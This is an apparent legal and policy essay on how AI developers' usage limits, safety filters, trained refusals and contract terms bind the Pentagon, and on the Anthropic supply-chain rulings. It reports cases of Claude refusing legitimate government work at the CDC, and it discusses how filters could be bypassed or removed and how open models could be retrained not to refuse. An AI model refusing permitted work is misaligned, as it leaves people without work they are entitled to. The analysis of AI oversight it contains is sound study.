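In the example, the company would first send a claim to the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the agency that ran the search. The officer normally has 60 days to decide a large claim or set a later date for the decision. The company could then appeal to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year, and either case could take years to resolve.

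Meanwhile, the company would probably have to keep the model running. The standard disputes clause, reproduced in FindLaw's *48.52.233-1 Disputes*, requires the contractor to "proceed diligently" and comply with any decision of the contracting officer. If the officer decides that the contract allows the search, a company that refuses to help risks breaching the contract itself. *Duty to Diligently Proceed with Performance*, from the law firm Cohen Seglias' contracting database, explains that such a refusal generally counts as abandoning or repudiating the contract.

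The ordinary clause covers only claims "arising under" the contract, which the federal rule *33.213 Obligation to continue performance* defines as claims that another contract clause can resolve, such as a clause that adjusts the price after a change of plan. A forbidden use would often be a breach that no other clause resolves, so the company might be free to stop work if the breach were serious enough. But under *48 C.F.R. § 233.215*, defense contracts use a broader clause, which also covers breach claims, when the contracting officer finds continued performance "vital to the national security". An officer could easily make that finding about a frontier model on classified networks.

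Under GSA's terms, a supplier that thinks an agency has broken the license may not suspend the agency's rights unless the contract allows it, and must keep performing while it pursues its claim. A court may order the government to stop only where a statute explicitly provides for such an order. The supplier also can't change the government's rights by updating its usage policy after the sale, so it needs the agency's consent to close any loophole it discovers. These terms apply to GSA contracts, not to the Pentagon's 2025 AI awards, but they are a good guide to what the government normally expects.

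### What a court could award

Contract damages compensate the company for its own losses. In the example, the agency would have paid the $500,000 to use the model, so the company might struggle to show that it lost anything but some of its reputation. The 50 million people whose records the model read have a stronger grievance, but they didn't sign the contract.

A large penalty in the license might not help either, because the Anti-Deficiency Act bars agencies from promising money that Congress has not provided, and GSA's terms strike out any penalty that would violate the Act.

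A ruling on what the contract means could be more useful than damages. Boards and courts can sometimes issue such a ruling even when no money is at stake. It would come too late to stop the first search, but officials would find it hard to run a second after a judge had said the contract forbade it. A two-year contract might expire before the ruling, though the government would probably reuse the wording in the next one.

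Secrecy could prevent a court from resolving a contract dispute with the government. After the Navy canceled a stealth aircraft in 1991, its builders argued that the government had contributed to their delays by withholding what it knew about stealth technology. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court decided that judges could not resolve this argument without exposing state secrets, so it left both sides where they were before the lawsuit. If a dispute over an agency's classified search ended the same way, the agency would keep the results.

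### Other transaction agreements

The Pentagon's July 2025 awards were other transaction agreements. ACC (2025), an association of corporate lawyers, lists the Contract Disputes Act among the laws that do not apply to these agreements, and Tillipman makes the same point, citing the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023). A company with such an agreement is not automatically required to keep performing during a dispute, but it also has no automatic right to a contracting officer's decision or an appeal to the board.

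A company with strong bargaining power could obtain usage reports, a right to suspend one forbidden use, or a quick hearing before a neutral expert with a security clearance, while a weaker company might promise to keep the model running whatever happens. If the agreement has no dispute procedure, the company could probably still sue in the Court of Federal Claims, but the lawsuit would again be slow and mostly about money.

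OpenAI has not said what kind of agreement governs its classified work. The documents that Biddle obtained suggest that the company and the Pentagon amended OpenAI's 2025 award, so the classified work probably falls under an other transaction agreement too. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement's dispute terms favor OpenAI or the Pentagon, because neither has published them.

### When another company supplies the model

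Anthropic's position was more complicated because Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, which had separate contracts with Anthropic and the Pentagon. The district court found that the Pentagon's "platform partners" had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. If an agency broke the policy, Anthropic's most direct claim might be against its business partner rather than the agency.

A subcontractor normally can't bring its own claim against the government under the Contract Disputes Act. It needs the main contractor to bring the claim for it, and Palantir has little reason to sue a major customer over another company's principles.

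The two contracts may also have different terms. Michael's memo described the use Anthropic had asked about as "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon's main contractor. If Anthropic had disagreed, it would have been arguing about a contract the Pentagon hadn't signed. To bind the agency, the red line has to appear in the agency's own contract with the integrator (the company that builds the model into a larger system), and the developer needs some right to enforce it under that contract.

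An integrator can help with enforcement if it sees more than the developer does. It runs the software around the model and might keep records of which analyst sent which request. But those records help the developer only if the integrator is allowed to share them, and it often isn't when they are classified.

### Ending the contract

OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement with the Pentagon over a violation, though it doesn't expect one. That threat has some force, but Tillipman points out that the conduct has already happened by the time a company terminates. Contracts also often give the other side notice and time to fix a breach. In the example, the agency might fix the breach by promising not to repeat the search, and it would still have its list of suspected agents.

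Termination is also too drastic for most breaches. To punish one office for one search, OpenAI would have to cut off every user under the agreement, including any who relied on its models in combat. Officials know a company would hesitate to do this, so the threat is least convincing for a single, limited violation.

The government might not let the company withdraw. When President Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude, he threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. This is untested because Anthropic never tried to withdraw.

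Events after the ban support the report about dependence. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) notes that Claude continued to process targets in Palantir's Maven system during the war with Iran because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove. The government itself had ordered Claude's removal. The Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models in late April, Axios reported, although a court order had suspended the ban by then.

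Terminating the contract would also leave the Pentagon able to use Claude without permission, because Anthropic can't shut down a deployed model. Anthropic would then need another lawsuit to stop that use.

### Control through the cloud

OpenAI says other labs have relied mainly on usage policies and that its own approach protects better. The court's findings about Anthropic support the first part of that claim. OpenAI runs its own safety stack and can update it. If the stack detected the search in the example, it could block the search before the model read any files, sooner than any lawsuit could.

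Tillipman (2026) thinks OpenAI's control of the system may constrain the military more than the written limits Anthropic wanted. That would be an odd outcome for the Pentagon. After rejecting Anthropic's two stated exceptions on principle, it would have accepted filters that OpenAI can change on its own, and commanders can't plan around those as easily as around a written rule.

Filters examine requests and answers, which may not reveal where the data came from or why an analyst wants it, so an unlawful search of Americans' records can look much like a lawful search of foreigners' records. The volume of use is also a problem. Warren (2026), a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Hegseth, quotes the Pentagon as saying that 1.3 million of its employees had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. If the total were 30 million and filters flagged one prompt in a thousand, reviewers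 would have 30,000 cases to check, or about 200 a day.

OpenAI also argues that a cloud-only model can't power a fully autonomous weapon, but keeping the model in the cloud rules out only weapons that must work without a connection. A drone could still be steered from the cloud. Its commands would pass through servers where OpenAI's filters could catch them, so the protection against remote weapons comes from the filters.

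**People with clearances.** OpenAI says its own security-cleared engineers and safety researchers will be "in the loop". The 27 February amendment, which Biddle obtained, allows the company's engineers to work in places such as combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. They might well notice something a filter misses.

A specialist whom Astral Codex Ten consulted was very skeptical that the Pentagon would meaningfully include OpenAI's staff in sensitive work. A clearance does not entitle someone to see every secret program. Even most surveillance court judges did not know about President Bush's wiretapping program, and an AI company's engineers could not expect better treatment.

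Engineers who saw a forbidden search might not be allowed to describe it to managers who lack the right clearance. Their main job is also to help the military use the system, and Tillipman reports that Sam Altman has told OpenAI's staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." The engineers would be more useful as monitors if the contract named someone at the company to whom they could report violations and required the Pentagon to respond.

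### When a safeguard blocks a lawful use

The search for foreign agents is mostly legal, so if OpenAI's safety stack blocked it, the block would conflict with a contract that allows "all lawful purposes". Tillipman asks whether the safety stack or the contract's permission would prevail. OpenAI could point to its "full discretion" over the safety stack and to the contract's requirement that uses follow "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The Pentagon could answer that a company's filter is not such a protocol, and that Hegseth's January memo calls for models free of constraints on lawful military use.

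The amendment of 27 February may show whether the Pentagon can order a filter removed, but the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section before giving the document to The Intercept. It also blacked out the text under a heading about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the disputed earlier document described as models with "minimal refusal rates". A Pentagon spokesman later told Biddle that this phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI, but other wording could still let the Pentagon order a filter removed.

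Altman told his staff he hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for officials to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". If officials tolerate the filters because the models are good, the filters depend on OpenAI staying ahead of its competitors, and a rival with an equally good model and fewer filters could weaken them without anyone changing the contract.

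Google has reportedly promised to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, which settles the conflict in the government's favor. Its filters can still catch mistakes and careless requests, but they can't stop an agency that has decided to go ahead. Google would at least learn which protection the agency wanted removed.

A company can also train the model itself to refuse. This would work even on a closed network where the company can't see how the model is used, so it was the one technical limit Anthropic could have built into Claude Gov. In the constitution it uses to shape Claude's values, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But Abiri points out that the constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and that the company told TIME its military models "wouldn't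 necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

Training a model to refuse certain requests is risky for the military, because the model can wrongly refuse a legitimate request when nobody is available to correct it. The Pentagon also tests each model before using it, so it could reject one that refused too often. Training is therefore best suited to preventing uses that both sides want to exclude, such as openly illegal ones.

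### Preventing, punishing and informing

The measures differ mainly in whether they can act before the search is finished.

| Measure | Main effect | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Filters the company controls | Prevents | Recognizing the use; keeping control when the Pentagon objects |
| Refusals trained into the model | Prevents | The Pentagon accepting the model |
| Filters the government can have changed | Prevents only accidental or unauthorized use | The company knowing why the government wants a change |
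| Cleared company staff | Can warn in time | Access to the sensitive work and someone to tell |
| Contract ban without access to records | Punishes, usually with money | Someone revealing the breach |
| Right to terminate | Punishes | The Pentagon being able to manage without the model |
| Published contract terms | Informs the public | Evidence of what the agency did |

A contract ban can also prevent some uses without a lawsuit, because agency lawyers read contracts and most officials follow their advice. The Pentagon fought hard against a promise that Anthropic had no way to police, which suggests that it did not expect its staff to ignore it. Such a ban works best against an agency that respects its agreements but disagrees with the company about policy. It is weakest against officials willing to break the contract in secret, whom critics of an any-lawful-use clause worry about most.

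Publishing the terms also lets outsiders object when an agency breaks them, and public pressure has already led OpenAI to strengthen its surveillance wording. In July, Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of the Pentagon's agreements with eight AI companies and asked whether they allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". She wrote that, despite an earlier request, the department had disclosed only that the contracts permit lawful operational use on classified systems. Members of Congress can demand records and cut funding, which no AI company can do, but they first need to know which limits the Pentagon accepted.

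## The government's power to demand unrestricted terms

No one can enforce a company's red line unless the company keeps it through contract negotiations. The government can press the company to drop it in three ways, each with its own legal limits.

| Power | What the government does | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another vendor | Stops buying from the company | It may not use the decision to punish protected speech |
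| Exclusion from the supply chain | Also keeps the company's product out of contractors' work for the agency | The risk must fit the definition in a supply chain statute |
| Compelled supply | Orders the company to provide the product | The order must fall within the Defense Production Act |

Nobody in Anthropic's lawsuits disputed the government's right to choose its vendors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company is also free to criticize the government and decline its business.

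The First Amendment limits this power. Under a 1996 Supreme Court decision, an agency generally can't drop a contractor for speaking about a matter of public concern, unless the agency's interests as a buyer outweigh the contractor's right to speak. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president. The lawyer would not say yes or no, and Lin wrote that existing law already prohibits ending a contract for that reason.

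### The threat to compel supply

Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act when he met Amodei on 24 February. The Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president make companies accept defense orders and fill them first. A steel mill with orders from a carmaker and the Army, for instance, might have to fill the Army's first. Hegseth was threatening to go beyond priority and make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.

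Under the federal regulations on priority orders, a supplier may not impose worse terms on a priority order than on comparable ordinary orders. But it may reject the order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment" or wants something the supplier doesn't provide. Anthropic could have argued that its two red lines were regular terms because they had always applied to the Pentagon. The government could have replied that Anthropic already varied its usage policy from customer to customer and had just offered to drop most of it. No court has ruled on whether an AI company's usage policy counts as a term of sale.

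Much would also depend on what the government ordered. Anthropic's limits on Pentagon surveillance and weapons existed only in the contract, so an order to waive them would have required no engineering. An order to train a new model that never refuses would demand far more, because the company would have to create a product it had chosen not to make. Anthropic could also argue that choosing a model's values is a form of expression.

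Hegseth never used the Act. By the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favor of a supply chain risk designation, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Some senators called making both threats an "incoherent and extreme position", the law firm Venable reports in *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Lin also saw a contradiction, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security just days before Hegseth called it a danger.

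The two threats could make sense together in some cases, since a military can depend on a supplier it doesn't trust. But the Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, and forcing an unwilling company to keep supplying that model would be an odd response.

### Two supply chain laws

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two statutes. Congress passed the first, Section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The second, Section 4713 of Title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

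| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it covers | Technology for national security systems | Information technology more broadly |
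| Notice to the supplier | The statute has no general requirement | Before the decision, unless national security makes it urgent |
| Which court reviews it | An ordinary federal court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

Both laws require a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 4713 covers many more purchases, including those of products in which information technology is only incidental, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. Section 4713 lets the Pentagon tell its contractors to leave a company out of their subcontracts.

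Neither statute lets the Pentagon control a contractor's private business. Hegseth claimed that power anyway on 27 February, when he announced that anyone who does business with the military was forbidden to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government later conceded that no statute authorized this. Its lawyers also narrowed the Section 3252 designation in court, as the law firm Wiley describes in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that a contractor with a general license could even use it to write software for a national security system.

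### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled on President Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's announcement and the formal designation under Section 3252. She found for Anthropic on nearly every claim but rejected its argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers.

Lin read the statute, Section 3252, as covering hidden acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms, and she wrote that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The six identical letters Hegseth sent to congressional committees didn't discuss less intrusive measures. The under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but Emil Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

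Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and that the security rationale was a pretext. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both red lines were in place. Its records contain no supply chain concern about the company before 2 March, the first business day after Hegseth announced his decision. In a memo that day, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

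The rationale also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only future versions of the model.

Lin held that due process required the government to let Anthropic respond before penalizing it, because the situation was not urgent. An earlier hearing could have made a difference, because the company could have explained that it had no means of disabling a deployed model.

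Thayer thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The appeals court gave that uncertainty much more weight.

### The appeals court's ruling

The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of interfering with military purchasing during a war. On 25 September they upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

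The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies on what Anthropic builds into Claude. The argument has four steps:

1. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, partly through its written constitution for Claude.
2. More than once, these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
3. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed.
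4. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to perform, and this describes Anthropic.

Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic pointed out that it can't turn Claude off remotely. Katsas answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

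Katsas also found no retaliation, in a part of the opinion that First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh reproduces in Reason. Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he saw no causal link between the two. The Pentagon gave Anthropic the July 2025 agreement even though the company had called for limits on AI since its founding, and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally refused the "all lawful uses" term.

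The majority held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, considered the company's reply and refused on 3 June to reverse its decision. The majority also held that Hegseth could reasonably prefer "a clean break" to the less intrusive measure of examining each contractor's use of Claude.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

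Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her dissent rests on the meaning of "manipulate." The word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so she read it as meaning something similarly deceptive and subversive. She concluded that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. That settled the case for her, so she did not decide the First Amendment question.

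Henderson also wrote that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The majority has a reasonable textual argument. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item on the list, which suggests that the others don't require malice. It also wrote "any person" in 2018, where it had written "an adversary" in 2010. But if "manipulate" has no limit, a software company that removes a feature in an update has manipulated its product to deny a function, which Congress is unlikely to have intended. Kevin Frazier (2026) makes a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, noting that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling and arguing that the law's legislative history points to different threats.

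The three readings give different answers for different suppliers:

| What the supplier does | Lin on Section 3252 | Majority on Section 4713 | Henderson on Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly plants code that disables a system | Covered, if the supplier is an adversary | Covered | Covered |
| Openly trains a model to refuse some lawful requests | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Forbids a use in the contract but not in the model | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |

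The uncertain case is close to Anthropic's. A contract term does not change how a product works, but the majority treated the dispute over the contract as a reason to doubt how Claude would behave.

### Why the courts reached different results

Much of the difference comes from the statutes. According to Bot Mutiny, Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but that her decision did not control his. The courts also reviewed different actions. Lin assessed a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which are much harder to defend as security measures than one department's decision about its own systems.

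The best-documented cases of Claude refusing government work occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin gave them little weight because the agency had used the commercial version of Claude and nothing suggested that anyone there suspected Anthropic of malice or even carelessness. Katsas thought even innocent refusals mattered because they showed that Anthropic's training could stop Claude from doing a government task.

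Both treatments follow from the statutes, but the refusals are weak evidence about the Pentagon's systems, which ran a different version of the model. The refusals also don't distinguish Anthropic from its competitors, because every leading model refuses some requests. OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon behind filters that it controls, so it could block a task more directly than Anthropic could. OpenAI's position supports Henderson's warning, because on the majority's reading the Pentagon could probably exclude the company too, and its protection comes from having accepted the Pentagon's terms.

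Lin found that Anthropic had only asked about the overseas operation and had done nothing to stop it. Katsas focused on the doubt the episode left. On Lin's account, that doubt seems minor, because Anthropic could not have interrupted a deployed model. The worry about future versions is more serious. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, but a test could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances.

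Amodei refused the term and criticized the Pentagon in the same public statement on 26 February, so the timing doesn't settle whether Anthropic suffered for its speech or for its contract position. But Hegseth had issued his ultimatum two days earlier, and he tied the designation to whether Anthropic accepted the term, not to whether it stayed quiet. This supports the appeals court's view that the Pentagon cut Anthropic off over its contract position. Lin's view that the government was retaliating for speech better fits the scale of the response. Anthropic's contract terms at the Pentagon gave the Department of Housing or the Treasury no reason to drop Claude, and Michael cited the company's press statements in his memo among the reasons for calling it a risk.

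### What the government may still do

Both rulings let the Pentagon stop using Claude, end Anthropic's contracts under the normal rules and buy from other companies. They also let it demand an any-lawful-use clause from every supplier. Lin objected to the punishment that followed Anthropic's refusal, not to the demand itself.

For now, the Pentagon can also use Section 4713 to keep Claude out of its contractors' work for the department. Civilian agencies may use Claude or choose something else for ordinary reasons, but they may not carry out Trump's ban. Contractors may still decide that separating their military and civilian work isn't worth the trouble. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

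Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with earlier decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth denied it the advance notice Congress required. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, urged the court to agree, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

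The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch. That is a small sample, and full courts rarely rehear cases, but this one is a plausible candidate because the panel was divided and its reading of the statute affects every company that sells technology to the government.

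The California case isn't over either. The government appealed Lin's preliminary order in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the court in Washington had ruled.

### The draft clause for civilian agencies

Hegseth's January memo applies only to the Pentagon. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) circulated a draft clause that would make a similar demand on behalf of civilian agencies. The clause would give the government a license to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and would bar the system from refusing work because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. It is unclear whether GSA has put a final version into its contracts.

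The rule against refusals would matter as much as the license. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon leaves some doubt about whether the company's filters may block a lawful request, but the draft clause would largely settle that question in the government's favor. Under such a clause, the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could have been a breach of contract instead of a technical problem to fix.

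An any-lawful-use clause would also permit more at agencies with domestic missions, such as the FBI, than at the Pentagon. A company worried mainly about domestic surveillance has more reason to resist the clause in contracts with those agencies.

A standard clause is also harder to challenge than the government's treatment of Anthropic. If GSA asks every supplier for the same terms, a company that refuses just loses the sale and can't easily claim that the government is punishing it for its opinions.

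### What Anthropic stood to lose

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and Anthropic could have afforded to lose it. But Anthropic told the court that the government's actions together could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the agreement's maximum yearly value. So most of the pressure on Anthropic came from the threat to its other business, a threat that neither supply chain statute authorized.

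The estimate came from a company seeking a court order, so it may be high. The government noted that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because her preliminary order had been protecting the company since 26 March. Anthropic had already suffered some damage by then. More than 100 business customers had told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in work unrelated to weapons for the Food and Drug Administration.

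The trade associations that supported Anthropic said their members feared similar treatment. If the ruling on Section 4713 stands, a company considering a red line must weigh the risk of exclusion as well as the loss of a contract.

### Rivals and open models

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. This was his strongest bargaining point, and it required no special legal power. By May, seven other companies had agreements for classified work.

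A single willing supplier can be enough to defeat a red line. Suppose six companies could each meet the Pentagon's needs, and each has a 70% chance of holding firm. If they decide independently, all six hold firm only about 12% of the time. In practice they watch one another. One company's refusal may encourage others, but the government's treatment of Anthropic probably discouraged them. The companies could improve their odds by agreeing to refuse together, but antitrust law makes that risky for competitors.

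Open-weight models further weaken a company's bargaining position. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior, so anyone can download and run a copy. The Pentagon could run one on its own computers and retrain it not to refuse requests, and the developer could not cut off access. Nvidia and Reflection, two of the companies with Pentagon agreements, develop such models.

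A license for an open model can still forbid certain uses. Meta's license for its Llama models prohibited military use until the company made an exception for the US government in 2024. But the developer is even less likely to detect a violation than Anthropic was. The most capable open models also trail the best closed ones and come mostly from Chinese companies, whose models the Pentagon is unlikely to trust. For now, open models can replace closed ones more easily in routine work, such as sorting documents, than in tasks that need the best model available.

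### Employees and customers

AI companies compete hard for a small number of skilled researchers, so their employees have some influence. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested, the company decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. But the protest did little to change what the Pentagon could do. Palantir and others took over the work, and Maven became the targeting system that the military used in the war with Iran.

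The protests of 2026 achieved less. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a direct competitor, but both companies signed classified agreements. Google signed its agreement despite an appeal from its employees.

Public backlash against OpenAI's February agreement led the company to seek stronger wording on surveillance within days. Anthropic, however, had a reason to settle because the businesses that contacted it were worried about the government's reaction. Public pressure seems to work best when a company depends on individual subscribers and critics can point to a specific sentence they want changed.

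### When the Pentagon needs the best model

A company has the most bargaining power when no competitor can do what its model does. Trump wrote on 27 February that the government didn't need Anthropic's technology. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would provide its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials were discussing ways to work together. Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos.

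The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly used Mythos while the Section 4713 designation was in force. This suggests that officials will work around a ban when a model is valuable enough. It doesn't show that they would accept a red line in return, because neither of Anthropic's restrictions covers defending computer networks, so the Pentagon gave up little by using Mythos for that.

Such a technical lead also tends to be temporary, since a competitor may release an equally good model within months. The Pentagon takes longer than that to test a replacement, move it onto classified networks and retrain staff, so it can still depend on a model after the lead is gone. Anthropic could have used that dependence on Claude to demand better terms, but instead it offered to help the Pentagon switch.

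The same dependence makes coercion more tempting. The Pentagon has much more reason to use the Defense Production Act against the only company with a model it urgently needs than against one it can easily replace. A company with a large lead may therefore find it harder to hold its red line in a crisis than its bargaining position suggests, particularly if the courts have not yet decided whether the Act can override the company's terms.

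## What contracts and statutes should say on each view

The contract terms that a company or government should ask for depend on whether it thinks that existing law suffices, that the law lags behind AI, or that legislatures should write new rules.

| Term | If existing law suffices | If the law lags behind AI | If legislatures should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful use, with "lawful" defined | Any lawful use outside a short list | Any lawful use outside a short, temporary list |
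| Forbidden uses | Only what law and written policy forbid | Defined uses, whatever the law says | The same uses, until a statute deals with them |
| Who interprets | The agency's lawyers, then the courts | A neutral expert with a clearance | The agency, which reports its reading to Congress |
| Change of law | The contract follows it | The list stays the same | A statute replaces the matching limit |
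| Monitoring | Inspectors general | An auditor both sides choose | Congressional committees, using agency reports |
| Disputes | The company keeps working and sues later | Only the disputed use stops | The disputed use stops and Congress hears of it |
| Exit | Long notice, no interruption | Orderly handover | Orderly handover, with notice to Congress |

### A contract that relies on existing law

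An any-lawful-use clause should define "lawful", which Hegseth's memo does not do. People who think existing law is enough are relying on presidential orders and Pentagon directives as well as statutes, since most of the specific rules on autonomous weapons are Pentagon policy. The clause should therefore permit only uses that comply with all three. Otherwise the Pentagon could cite its directives to defend the clause, then argue in a dispute that breaching a directive isn't unlawful.

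The contract would follow the law, whether the law tightened or loosened. The company would have no say in this, but the agency could promise to tell it about any change or waiver of a policy that the contract relies on. The company could then decide whether to renew.

This view also depends on public institutions catching officials who break the law, which requires records. The agency should write a legal review before each new kind of use, log the model's prompts and answers, and give its inspector general access to both. If its lawyers conclude in secret that the president may override a statute, as John Yoo did in 2001, the intelligence committees should receive the opinion.

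The company's main duty would be to provide uninterrupted service, including during any dispute. It would also disclose the kinds of request the model refuses and give perhaps six months' notice before leaving, the same time Trump gave agencies to phase out Claude. Congress has already acted on a similar worry. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) reports that the defense act for fiscal 2026 bars the Pentagon from buying missile defense as a subscription, amid fears that a contractor could switch it off.

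### A contract for law that lags

If the law lags behind AI, the contract needs its own definitions. Its definition of surveillance could borrow from the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced on 17 March. The bill would stop the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", wherever the data came from.

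An articulable basis is one that an official can state. The wording covers purchased data and makes no exception for results that an agency calls incidental. In the earlier example, the agency could look up a named suspect in its 50 million files but could not have a model read everyone's records to find suspects.

For weapons, the contract could require a person to select each target, or a specific group of targets, before the model directs lethal force. It would need an exception for defenses against missiles and drones. Because Amodei's objection was about reliability, the parties should test each new model and drop that requirement in settings where the model proves reliable enough.

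An auditor with a security clearance could check the agency's logs and tell the company only whether the agency had complied. What the auditor found would depend heavily on how they chose what to read. If one prompt in a thousand broke the rules, a random sample of 3,000 prompts would catch at least one violation 95% of the time. But an analyst could start a search of 50 million files with a single prompt, and if there were 30 million prompts in the logs, the same sample would have a one in 10,000 chance of including it. The search would use about 500 billion tokens, so an auditor who started with the largest jobs would probably find it quickly.

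If the two sides disagree about a use, only that use should stop, and a neutral expert should settle the dispute within days. In an emergency, a senior official could override the pause by certifying the need in writing. This would answer Michael's complaint about having to phone the company in a crisis, because the override would not need the company's consent.

Either side could leave the contract after a handover period. The government should also promise not to treat a company's open enforcement of the contract as a supply chain risk. That promise would be valuable after the appeals court's ruling. But a contract probably can't remove a power that Congress gave the secretary, so a company might get only damages if he broke the promise.

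### A contract that waits for Congress

Someone who wants legislatures to decide could accept the same limits as a stopgap, but it is hard to specify when they should end. A limit should lapse only when a statute expressly permits, forbids or sets conditions on the use that the contract describes. A limit that lapsed as soon as Congress "addressed" autonomous weapons would be useless, because Congress already requires reports on them. The limit should return if the statute that ended it expires, as Section 702 did in June.

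If a contract's limits expire after two years whether or not Congress has acted, the Pentagon can wait for them to lapse. But if they never expire, a company's rule could take the place of legislation indefinitely. One compromise is to let the limits end with the contract and require both sides to explain publicly, at renewal, why they are keeping or dropping them.

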